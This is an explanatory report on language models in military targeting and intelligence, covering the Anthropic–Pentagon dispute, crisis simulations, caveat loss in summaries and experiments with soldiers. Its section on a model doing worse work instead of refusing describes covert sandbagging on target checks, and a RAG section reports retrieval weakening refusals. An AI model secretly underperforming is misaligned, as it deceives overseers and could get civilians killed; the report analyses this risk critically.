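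Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the limits partly on the basis of Anthropic's knowledge of Claude, which he said could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and might, when used for surveillance, collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a standard because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

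Anthropic's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. A developer has tested its model more than anyone else and may well know that it is not ready for a task, much as a manufacturer knows the load a crane can lift. Whether the law protects Americans well enough from surveillance is mainly a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority. A supplier can still decline to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere.

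OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a position closer to the Pentagon's. According to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quotes, he told employees who might have views on particular military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that." OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first told the California court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and the government came to argue that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgements into a future version. Lin found no basis for expecting this, but the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" it. The two opinions agree that after delivery, a developer can influence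 the model's behaviour mainly through the next version.

The argument was almost entirely about Anthropic, the developer, and the Pentagon, the customer. Palantir received less public attention, although its software determines what Claude receives and what users see of Claude's answers. Neither a limit in Anthropic's contract nor a Pentagon rule that every use be lawful can ensure that Claude gets enough context to recognise a forbidden task.

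### Ninety simulated crises

Replacing one model with another may change the advice that officers get, even if the screen looks the same. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how far models can differ by testing OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 30 simulated crises each.

In each crisis, one model played all six fictional countries. For 14 turns, each country chose three actions from a menu of 30 that included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were against military targets, five against dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five against civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties based on real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

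Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Depending on the model, between 17 and 67 percent of crises included at least one such strike. Expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike averaged 28.4 for Llama 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the experiment, they rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The number of civilian strikes did not differ detectably between crises set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

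In each crisis, six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 percent of the time. With 30 crises per model, only the difference between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 is statistically reliable, and GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly equal either model's.

All three models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim that his results predict how military versions behave. The test was also unlike most targeting because its menu labelled a hospital as a hospital. An officer reviewing the model's advice would spot the problem at once. In Minab the label was wrong, and a model with a perfect score on this benchmark could still have recommended the strike.

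Llama 3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5 when both had the same instructions and options. Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning it can work with different models. That makes Claude easier to replace, but the replacement may not refuse the same requests or propose the same plans.

Drinkall also describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues that gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. He considers refusals useful but insufficient, because many decisions in war are legally doubtful but not plainly forbidden. For example, a model could refuse every order to bomb a hospital and still propose too many strikes on railway stations.

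### When a model does worse work instead of refusing

A model could also secretly hold back effort on a task instead of declining it. For a military staff, this would be more dangerous than a refusal.

In a hypothetical case, a staff asks a model to check 100 target files, ten of which describe buildings that are now schools. Working normally, the model finds eight of the ten. If it secretly put in less effort because of doubts about helping with a strike, it might find only five.

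| Model's response | Files the staff believe are clear | Schools among them |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work normally | 92 | 2 |
| Refuses openly | 0 | 0 |
| Does worse work without saying so | 95 | 5 |

If the model refuses openly, the staff know that they still have 100 files to check. The delay may anger them, but they can give the job to analysts or another model. If the model secretly reduces its effort instead, they get a finished report and have no reason to check the files again. If they know from earlier tests that the model usually misses two schools in ten, they will also trust the report more than they should. The model would have reduced its effort because it had doubts about helping with a strike, but the extra schools it missed would make the strike more likely to hit children.

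An integrator can accidentally hide a refusal that the model made openly. If the software treats the refusal as a search with no results and displays an empty list, the officer will think the model looked and found nothing. The crew of the Gettysburg made a similar mistake with their faulty IFF. Software can avoid this by showing that the model declined and any reason it gave, and by recording which part of the task remains undone.

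The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would make Claude hold back on purpose. Excluding one company would not remove the wider risk, since the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The Pentagon could check for this behaviour in its pre-deployment tests by giving a model the same task twice, once with a military purpose and once with a civilian one. It would have to repeat the comparison for each new version, because a newly trained model may show the behaviour even if its predecessor did not. Users are unlikely to catch what the tests miss. The CDC's staff could see that Claude had refused their prompts, and Anthropic and its partners then dealt with the problem. If Claude had instead given them poor answers without saying so, the staff might not have known there was anything to report.

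## Intelligence briefings written by language models: what happens to doubt

A language model can mislead its readers even when it puts full effort into the task. If it summarises an intelligence report and leaves out the analyst's doubts, a commander may come away far too certain, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

### How analysts express doubt

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets rules for how US intelligence analysts express doubt. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive. When analysts state how likely something is, they must choose from one of two sets of words, with each word tied to a range of probabilities.

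| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes the basis for a judgement, including the number and quality of its sources, rather than the likelihood of the event. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces official wording that high confidence generally means good information from several sources. Because people confuse confidence with likelihood, the directive forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence.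 It also asks them to describe the age and credibility of their sources.

These requirements grew out of human failures. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

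Analysts don't always follow the directive's scale. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it. The same writer calls something "quite unlikely", meaning less than 30 percent, which covers the two lowest official ranges and part of the third. Readers also interpret these terms in their own ways. In a survey reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median reading of "likely" was 70 percent, within the official range. The median for "unlikely" was 20 percent, at the bottom of its range, so an analyst who uses the word to mean 40 percent may alarm readers less than intended.

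### One estimate on its way to a slide

Suppose an analyst writes about a coastal depot, and the report then passes through three rewrites. All the wording here is invented.

| Stage | Text | What this step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's report | The depot likely holds anti-ship missiles. We have low confidence in this judgement. It rests on one source, who visited two years ago. | |
| Summary | A source indicates that the depot likely holds anti-ship missiles. | Low confidence, age |
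| Summary of ten summaries | Anti-ship missiles are likely at the depot. | Single source |
| Slide | Depot: anti-ship missiles | "Likely" |

Each cut is easy to defend, because each writer had less space than the last. But of 100 depots that an analyst correctly describes as "likely" to hold missiles, between 20 and 45 hold none, and all 100 appear on the slide as confirmed. Without the confidence level, a commander also can't tell whether to send a drone to check before acting. If nine other documents quote the same source, then without the words "one source" all ten look like separate reports that agree, much like the two Patriot batteries that probably reported the same false track.

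If each of the three steps keeps a given caveat 80 percent of the time, a rate assumed here for illustration, the caveat reaches the reader 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The estimate has four caveats, and if each step loses them independently, all four arrive only about 7 percent of the time. To deliver one caveat 90 percent of the time, each step would have to keep it more than 96 percent of the time. A summariser that does well in a single-step test may therefore do poorly in a chain.

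### Retrieval can change both the text and the refusals

Software usually has to find the right documents before a model can summarise them. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection, adds the best passages to the model's prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. This reduces invented answers and lets users check where a statement came from.

Retrieval also adds more thresholds. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an offline assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts that splits manuals into passages of up to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The software picks the 20 passages closest to a question, scores them again with a second model, discards any that score below 0.1 and keeps at most five. This is reasonable for a technical manual, but in an intelligence report, a note at the end about the quality of the sources could land in a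 different passage from the judgement it qualifies. If the question is about missiles and the note never mentions them, the note may score too low to reach the language model. ODNI strongly encourages such notes, and its rule against combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence makes it easier to separate them by accident.

Retrieved documents can also weaken a model's refusals. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. Dangerous paragraphs explain only a small part of this rise, since about 95 percent of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and the rate with those sets was still 7.9 percent. In one case, a model turned a paragraph about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading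 pursuit. The researchers suspect that safety training covers direct questions better than requests to summarise documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent with safe documents, while GPT-4o's rose from 3.6 to 11.4 percent.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a follow-up, found a less uniform pattern. It tested five openly available models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with related documents that lacked it, or with random documents. All five gave the most unsafe answers when they had a document containing the answer. Ministral 3 8B, for example, correctly answered 26 percent of the harmful questions with no documents and 91 percent with the right document. Related documents without the answer made Qwen 2.5 less safe than it was with no documents, but Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral gave unsafe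 answers no more often than they did with no documents. The study excluded commercial models because the questions would have broken their terms of service.

A military archive contains far more about weapons than Wikipedia does, and officers usually have a legitimate reason to ask about them. The customer may want fewer refusals. But the integrator may change how often the model refuses by connecting the archive, without modifying the model itself.

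### What summaries leave out

The most detailed evidence on summaries comes from scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes: findings about a particular group turned into claims about everyone, past-tense results put into the present tense, and descriptions turned into recommendations.

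The change from past to present tense matters most for intelligence. When a summary turns "the source saw launchers at the depot" into "the depot has launchers", a statement about one visit becomes a statement about today. This removes the age of the information, even if the summariser never deleted a date.

The table gives the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that introduced a broader claim the abstract did not make.

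| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Telling models to be accurate made most of them worse, which is a problem for integrators who include that instruction. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's wording) to zero cut the odds of a broader claim by 76 percent compared with a setting of 0.7. Integrators can often choose the temperature, but chat users usually can't.

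These figures suggest that the assumed loss of one caveat in five isn't too high. The comparison is loose, though, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted broadened claims rather than missing probability words. The summaries often kept hedges such as "may" and "suggests", so they might keep "likely" more often than the number or age of the sources. All ten models are also old by now.

*Gavel* (2026) includes a somewhat newer model, GPT-5, and tests summaries of 100 long legal cases. Overall, the models were more likely to omit key information than to invent it, and for the longest files every model wrote a much shorter summary than people did. Omissions are harder to catch, because every sentence of a summary can match the source and a reviewer still has to reread the source to notice what is missing.

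### What readers infer from the wording

A caveat that reaches the slide may still not affect the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States, who read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia.

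Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants' ratings were higher for the right one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their ordinary prose did not convey.

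In another experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People responded strongly to the phrases, but longer explanations also made them more confident without helping them spot errors. When the researchers selected the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came much closer to the truth.

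An integrator could use that result by having software choose the opening phrase from the model's confidence score. This would not necessarily improve decisions. Participants chose the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions 82 percent of the time, and their accuracy did not improve, probably because they knew too little to do better than the model. An intelligence officer who knows the subject could do more with a warning, for instance by asking for a second source.

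By default, models tend to express too little doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models used few hedges and reported an average confidence of 94 percent, regardless of the quality of their explanations. In one of those studies, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe. If military models do the same, readers would get less help understanding uncertainty in more severe situations.

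### What the Pentagon and others are using

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

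The portal offers Google's Gemini and, since August, ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon expects ChatGPT to support document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and that the models have clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. A classified estimate like the one about the depot should therefore not pass through the portal. Officials also plan to put such models on secret and top-secret networks.

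Some of the readers are outside the military. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the portal to write reports for the legislators who oversee them. Harper writes that staff have also built 100,000 agents on it. Anyone who tells an agent to "summarise in three bullet points" is deciding, as an integrator does, how much room the summary has for doubt.

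According to CSIS, Maven combines documents with sensor data. The Marine Corps has added an AI tool for operational reports, which Terrill (2026) covers in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*. Janes reports that NATO's version also includes language models. None of these accounts explains whether the software's summaries keep the confidence levels analysts gave in the source documents.

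The Brazilian assistant is better documented, because Dantas and colleagues published a small trial. Four image analysts took a ten-question test on the manual for identifying radars and other electronic equipment. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant, running the openly available model Qwen 2.5 on a laptop, scored 8 in 7.1 minutes.

That time comes from a fast mode in which the model gave only the letter of its answer. In the standard mode it also had to write a justification of two to four lines, which Dantas and colleagues call essential for checking its work. It then took 20.3 minutes to get the same score, and one of the analysts was faster. Most of the speed advantage came from dropping the text that would let an analyst judge whether to believe the answer. Writing the justification didn't always improve the model's score, since the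 smaller Llama 3.1 scored 5 with it and 7 without.

The assistant also turns users' complaints into standing instructions. When a reviewer asked for numbered lists, the software added that rule to later prompts. An analyst tired of disclaimers could presumably remove them the same way. Later answers would then look more certain, even though the model and the manual had not changed.

The trial had four analysts and ten questions, so it can't establish that the assistant is as good as a person. Nobody has yet tested analysts working with the assistant, though Dantas and colleagues have designed an experiment to do so.

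The published accounts of these tools describe no military decision that went wrong because a language model dropped a caveat. The note that failed to reach the Minab target planners was in a separate tool, and no model is known to have dropped it from a summary. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because the tools are new, much of their use is secret, and somebody would have to compare a slide with the original report to notice a missing caveat.

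### People drop caveats too

A fair comparison for a model's summary is the one a tired staff officer would otherwise write late at night. People obscure uncertainty too, as they did in the 2002 Iraq estimate. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists studies in which readers preferred models' summaries to human ones, and in which the models invented less. It also gives reasons to doubt that models have solved the problem. One is that other models often do the judging and can favour text like their own. Even when models invent less, they may still omit as much.

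People did better than models when Peters and Chin-Yee compared them directly. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in NEJM Journal Watch's summaries of the same medical articles. But the Journal Watch summaries are written by experts for other experts, with time to do it properly. A tired generalist in a headquarters might do no better than the models, and nobody has published that comparison. Claude's summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their claims were.

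Integrators can also give more precise instructions about caveats than "avoid inaccuracies". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for a model that edits an answer in which every sentence carries a confidence level. The model may change the style but must keep the exact level of confidence for each claim. Because the levels are explicit, a checker can later compare the edited text against them.

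A confidence level alone would not be enough in the depot example. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single score can show that an output is risky but not why or what to do about it. Low confidence calls for a new photograph if the only source is two years old, but for a closer look at both sources if two good ones disagree. An integrator could store the likelihood, confidence level, number of sources and date in separate fields, and have ordinary software copy them to every summary and slide. The language model could then shorten the sentence but could not delete the date. But the fields would take up room, and a briefer with ten items on one slide may well delete them by hand.

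## Experiments with soldiers and cadets: what changes when the display changes

Even when a caveat or a probability reaches the screen, somebody still has to act on it. Researchers have tested how Israeli military personnel, West Point cadets, Australian trainee officers and American soldiers respond to software that gives them labels, scores or recommendations. In most of these experiments, people followed the software less readily than critics of military AI tend to assume. How reassuring that is depends on how often the software was right, and on whether the researchers assessed the quality of people's decisions or only counted approvals.

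### A replica of an Israeli targeting screen

The largest experiments, two studies of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, used a close replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting. Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech published the results in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Participants received intelligence about a target from either human officers or the system, assessed it, and decided whether to approve a strike. The key question, according to the project's University of Haifa page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was whether people would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient.

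Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. According to a reader's notes on the paper, posted under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, this detail consisted of three pieces of source data for each scenario. According to the same notes, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

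As Shereshevsky describes them, the experiments measured how willing participants were to approve strikes, not whether they approved the right ones. Suppose officers review 100 proposed targets, 80 valid and 20 mistaken. The numbers below are invented.

| | Valid targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human source | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| AI source, officers who check more carefully | 66 | 4 | 70 |
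| AI source, officers who simply distrust it | 56 | 14 | 70 |

In both AI rows, the officers approve 15 fewer strikes than they do with a human source. The careful officers approve four fewer strikes on valid targets and 11 fewer mistaken strikes, while the distrustful officers approve 14 fewer on valid targets and one fewer mistaken strike. Only the distrustful officers show algorithm aversion. Counting approvals can't distinguish the two groups, nor can it rule out a third possibility, that participants trusted the human officers too much.

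The same problem affects the second result. Source data could have closed the gap either by helping participants recognise good recommendations or by making every recommendation look better supported.

The experiments are still good evidence against the common claim that officers accept a target because a machine proposed it. They are weaker evidence on whether officers accept too many targets overall, since people could approve nearly everything from both sources and show no gap. Shereshevsky himself calls this a single study with clear limitations.

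### Cadets, and a label that carried no information

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point a task with right answers. The cadets looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

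| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| After advice described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After advice described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's descriptive statistics show higher overall rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often than the public.

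The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and members of the public in 9.0 percent, but these percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 8 percent of the time and members of the public 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

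Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. Cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

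The researchers also reported that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44 percent of rounds for cadets and 45 percent for the public. Those figures are hard to accept because they appear to count every round in which the AI was right and the participant didn't switch, even if the participant had already given the same answer. That would have happened often with cadets who were right most of the time on their own.

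The last two rows of the table show the most useful result for designers of integration layers. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

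The public hardly reacted to the description. An integrator who puts "validated" beside an unreliable detector could therefore mislead an officer trained to look for signs of reliability more than an untrained one.

The AI and human advisers were right only about half the time on a two-way choice, so the best strategy for anybody who could do the task was to ignore them. The experiment is weak evidence of how cadets would treat software that is right nine times in ten, when ignoring it would lead to more mistakes.

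### Trainee gunners who ignored the labels

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. The trainees watched filmed scenes in which a stranger appeared and took out a rifle, handgun, camera or phone, and they could click a mouse to shoot. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies objects on a screen.

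In the first round, 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for 27 new trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
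| Incorrect labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper gives these percentages for one of its two sets of clips, but their averages match its totals for both.)

Trainees had the most difficulty when the person on screen held an oddly shaped camera. When the person wore military clothing and the labels on the screen were incorrect, the modeled chance of a correct decision was 94 percent if he held a rifle and 32 percent if he held the camera. In blurred footage, the chance for the camera fell to 20 percent. These estimates imply that most trainees would have shot a person holding a camera. The paper also concludes that participants tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

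A correct label should have helped most in this case, because the software had information that the trainees could not easily see. In the clear footage, the model shows no benefit from replacing an incorrect label with a correct one. This is better evidence of under-use than a low approval rate, because there was a right answer and a mistake would have harmed a person in the scene.

The trainees may have had good reason to disregard the labels. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that the briefing had warned trainees the labels could be wrong. They also suggest that people naturally prefer what they see to what a machine tells them. The trainees were highly confident in their decisions even when they were mistaken, so they would rarely have felt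 they needed a second opinion.

The result for blurred footage is also much less certain than the one for clear footage. With only 27 people, even large effects can fail to reach statistical significance. For a person with a rifle, the statistical model's estimate of correct decisions was 87 percent with incorrect labels and 70 percent with none, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. An officer working from poor drone video should not assume that labels have no influence.

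### When does a confidence score help?

The labels in the Australian clips did not include probabilities. The clearest test of adding them is *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 Australian undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program called the Recommender proposed a vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or take the other vehicle.

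The researchers varied two features of the screen. In half the missions, every participant saw how the Recommender had reached its choice, with bar charts of each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. About half the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these words meant 90 and 60 percent, and the figures were accurate.

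With the bar charts, participants accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and found the work easier. But they did not reject more of the incorrect advice, although a careful reader could have spotted the Recommender's errors in the charts, such as a missing symbol for bad weather. They also became more inclined to agree with the program in general. If the extra detail on the Israeli screen worked the same way, approvals would have risen because participants accepted more good recommendations, without catching more bad ones.

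The confidence words had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but participants did use them. When the words described the Recommender as only somewhat confident, participants took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

This score was unlikely to help much. Each word appeared on half of the missions, so somebody who accepted every recommendation would be right 75 percent of the time. Somebody who accepted the 90 percent recommendations and reversed the 60 percent ones would be right 65 percent of the time (90 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second). Both scores were above 50 percent, so neither was a reason on its own to choose the other vehicle. The lower score could help only if it led people to check those recommendations more closely, and they were not good enough at checking to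 benefit.

The same paper describes an older experiment with pilots that had a different result. McGuirl and Sarter tested a system that advised pilots about ice on their aircraft. Its advice was right 89 percent of the time at high confidence and 25 percent at low confidence. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence followed bad advice less often than those who had only an overall reliability figure. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right. With two options and equal numbers of high- and low-confidence recommendations, taking the other option whenever confidence was low would be right 82 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always following the advice.

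So a score is most useful when its values fall on both sides of the point at which a person should act differently. In the vehicle task that point was 50 percent, because both kinds of mistake counted equally. It should be much higher for a strike. For the truck that might carry a rocket launcher it was 90 percent, so a display that separates 60 from 95 percent could change the choice between attacking and sending another drone. The students' result is therefore a poor reason to remove scores from a targeting screen.

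How busy people are may matter too. The paper lists earlier experiments in which participants doing a second task at the same time did better with a graded alarm ("ok", "potentially too high", "too high") than with a two-level one. A signal about where to look is more useful to someone who has no time to check everything, and a watch officer in a headquarters is closer to that situation than a student with a single screen.

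Explanations do not make every user more willing to accept advice. In a controlled experiment by the National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave recommendations that were easier to explain. Yet people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the agent varied how it presented them, although this variation was unrelated to the quality of the advice.

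### How the probability is drawn

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, used virtual reality to test ways of displaying a probability to active-duty US soldiers. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy while watching nearby windows for civilians. The figure always had a box around it, and in some blocks of trials the box came with a threat estimate, drawn either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The analysis covered 29 soldiers.

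Neither the dots nor the bar reduced errors overall, but both changed the kind of error that soldiers made with figures that started far away and wore unmixed camouflage. With the plain box, soldiers were careful about calling such a figure an enemy, and 18 percent of those calls were wrong, compared with 33 percent with the dots and 39 percent with the bar. "Friendly" calls were wrong nearly 40 percent of the time with all three displays.

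The researchers think that the soldiers were cautious because they had been trained to avoid friendly fire, and that they relied on the display more when the figure was hard to see. That is reasonable if the display identifies such figures better than the soldier can. In this simulation, however, the estimate became more accurate as the figure approached, so the soldiers gave up their caution at the distance where the estimate was least reliable. The experiment was small and the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain. But a team that looked only at the overall error rate would have concluded that the display made no difference and missed a possible increase in shots at friendly troops.

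Where the number appears also matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of marking AI detections on a military map: a label beside each target that gave the probability, and a dot that showed details only when users moved the cursor over it. Users had better awareness of the situation with the labels, which they could not avoid reading. The sample was small, and a map with hundreds of detections might not have room for the text. But the result fits the case of the Vincennes crew, whose large screens did not show altitude, which appeared on a separate display.

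None of these display experiments gave soldiers a score that was consistently too high, like the one from the Air Force's experimental target recogniser. The closest substitute is the empty description at West Point. It suggests that people who take confidence seriously will also take false confidence seriously, but the cadets had only ten rounds to learn that the confidence was false. An officer who uses the same system for months might learn to discount its scores, but only if told which detections were wrong.

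### Do the experiments contradict the reports from Gaza?

Soldiers in experiments have resisted AI, whereas intelligence officers have described approving targets in about 20 seconds, checking little more than that the person was a man. These findings may not conflict, because the conditions were very different.

| | Experiments | Officers' accounts from Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a decision | 7 or 10 seconds for cadets, up to 25 for students | About 20 seconds |
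| Number of decisions | 10 for cadets, 12 for Australian trainees, 200 for students | A list of up to 37,000 names |
| How often the advice was right | About 50% for cadets, 75% for students | About 90% in the army's own sample |
| Instruction | Make your own judgement | At times, check only the target's sex |
| Result of a mistake | A worse score | Somebody's death |

Time pressure alone can't explain the difference, because the cadets had less time than the officers and still rejected most wrong advice. But the cadets were comparing three visible features of an aircraft. Nobody can establish from phone records and informants' reports in 20 seconds whether a man belongs to an armed group.

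Accuracy is a more promising explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 20 names and found 18 correct will probably check the next one less carefully than a cadet whose adviser is wrong half the time. If so, experiments with inaccurate advisers will underestimate automation bias among people whose systems are usually right.

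Higher volume should shift results in the same direction. RUSI says hurried approvals probably result from a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. An experiment with ten aircraft in 12 minutes will not reproduce the fatigue.

The effect of real stakes is harder to predict. Real deaths might make officers more cautious, since the Israeli participants became more reluctant to approve AI recommendations as the expected harm to civilians rose. But real stakes could also push officers toward approval, because a refusal in war, unlike one in an experiment, may let an enemy fighter escape or anger a superior who wants more targets.

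The biggest difference between the experiments and Gaza is probably who decides how much checking to do. Participants could reject anything they liked, while the officers in Gaza were reportedly told to check only one thing. Georgia Tech (2026) similarly argues that lax Israeli rules of engagement likely mattered more for civilian deaths than automation bias did. Kahn and colleagues also warn that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. They think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong, and attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

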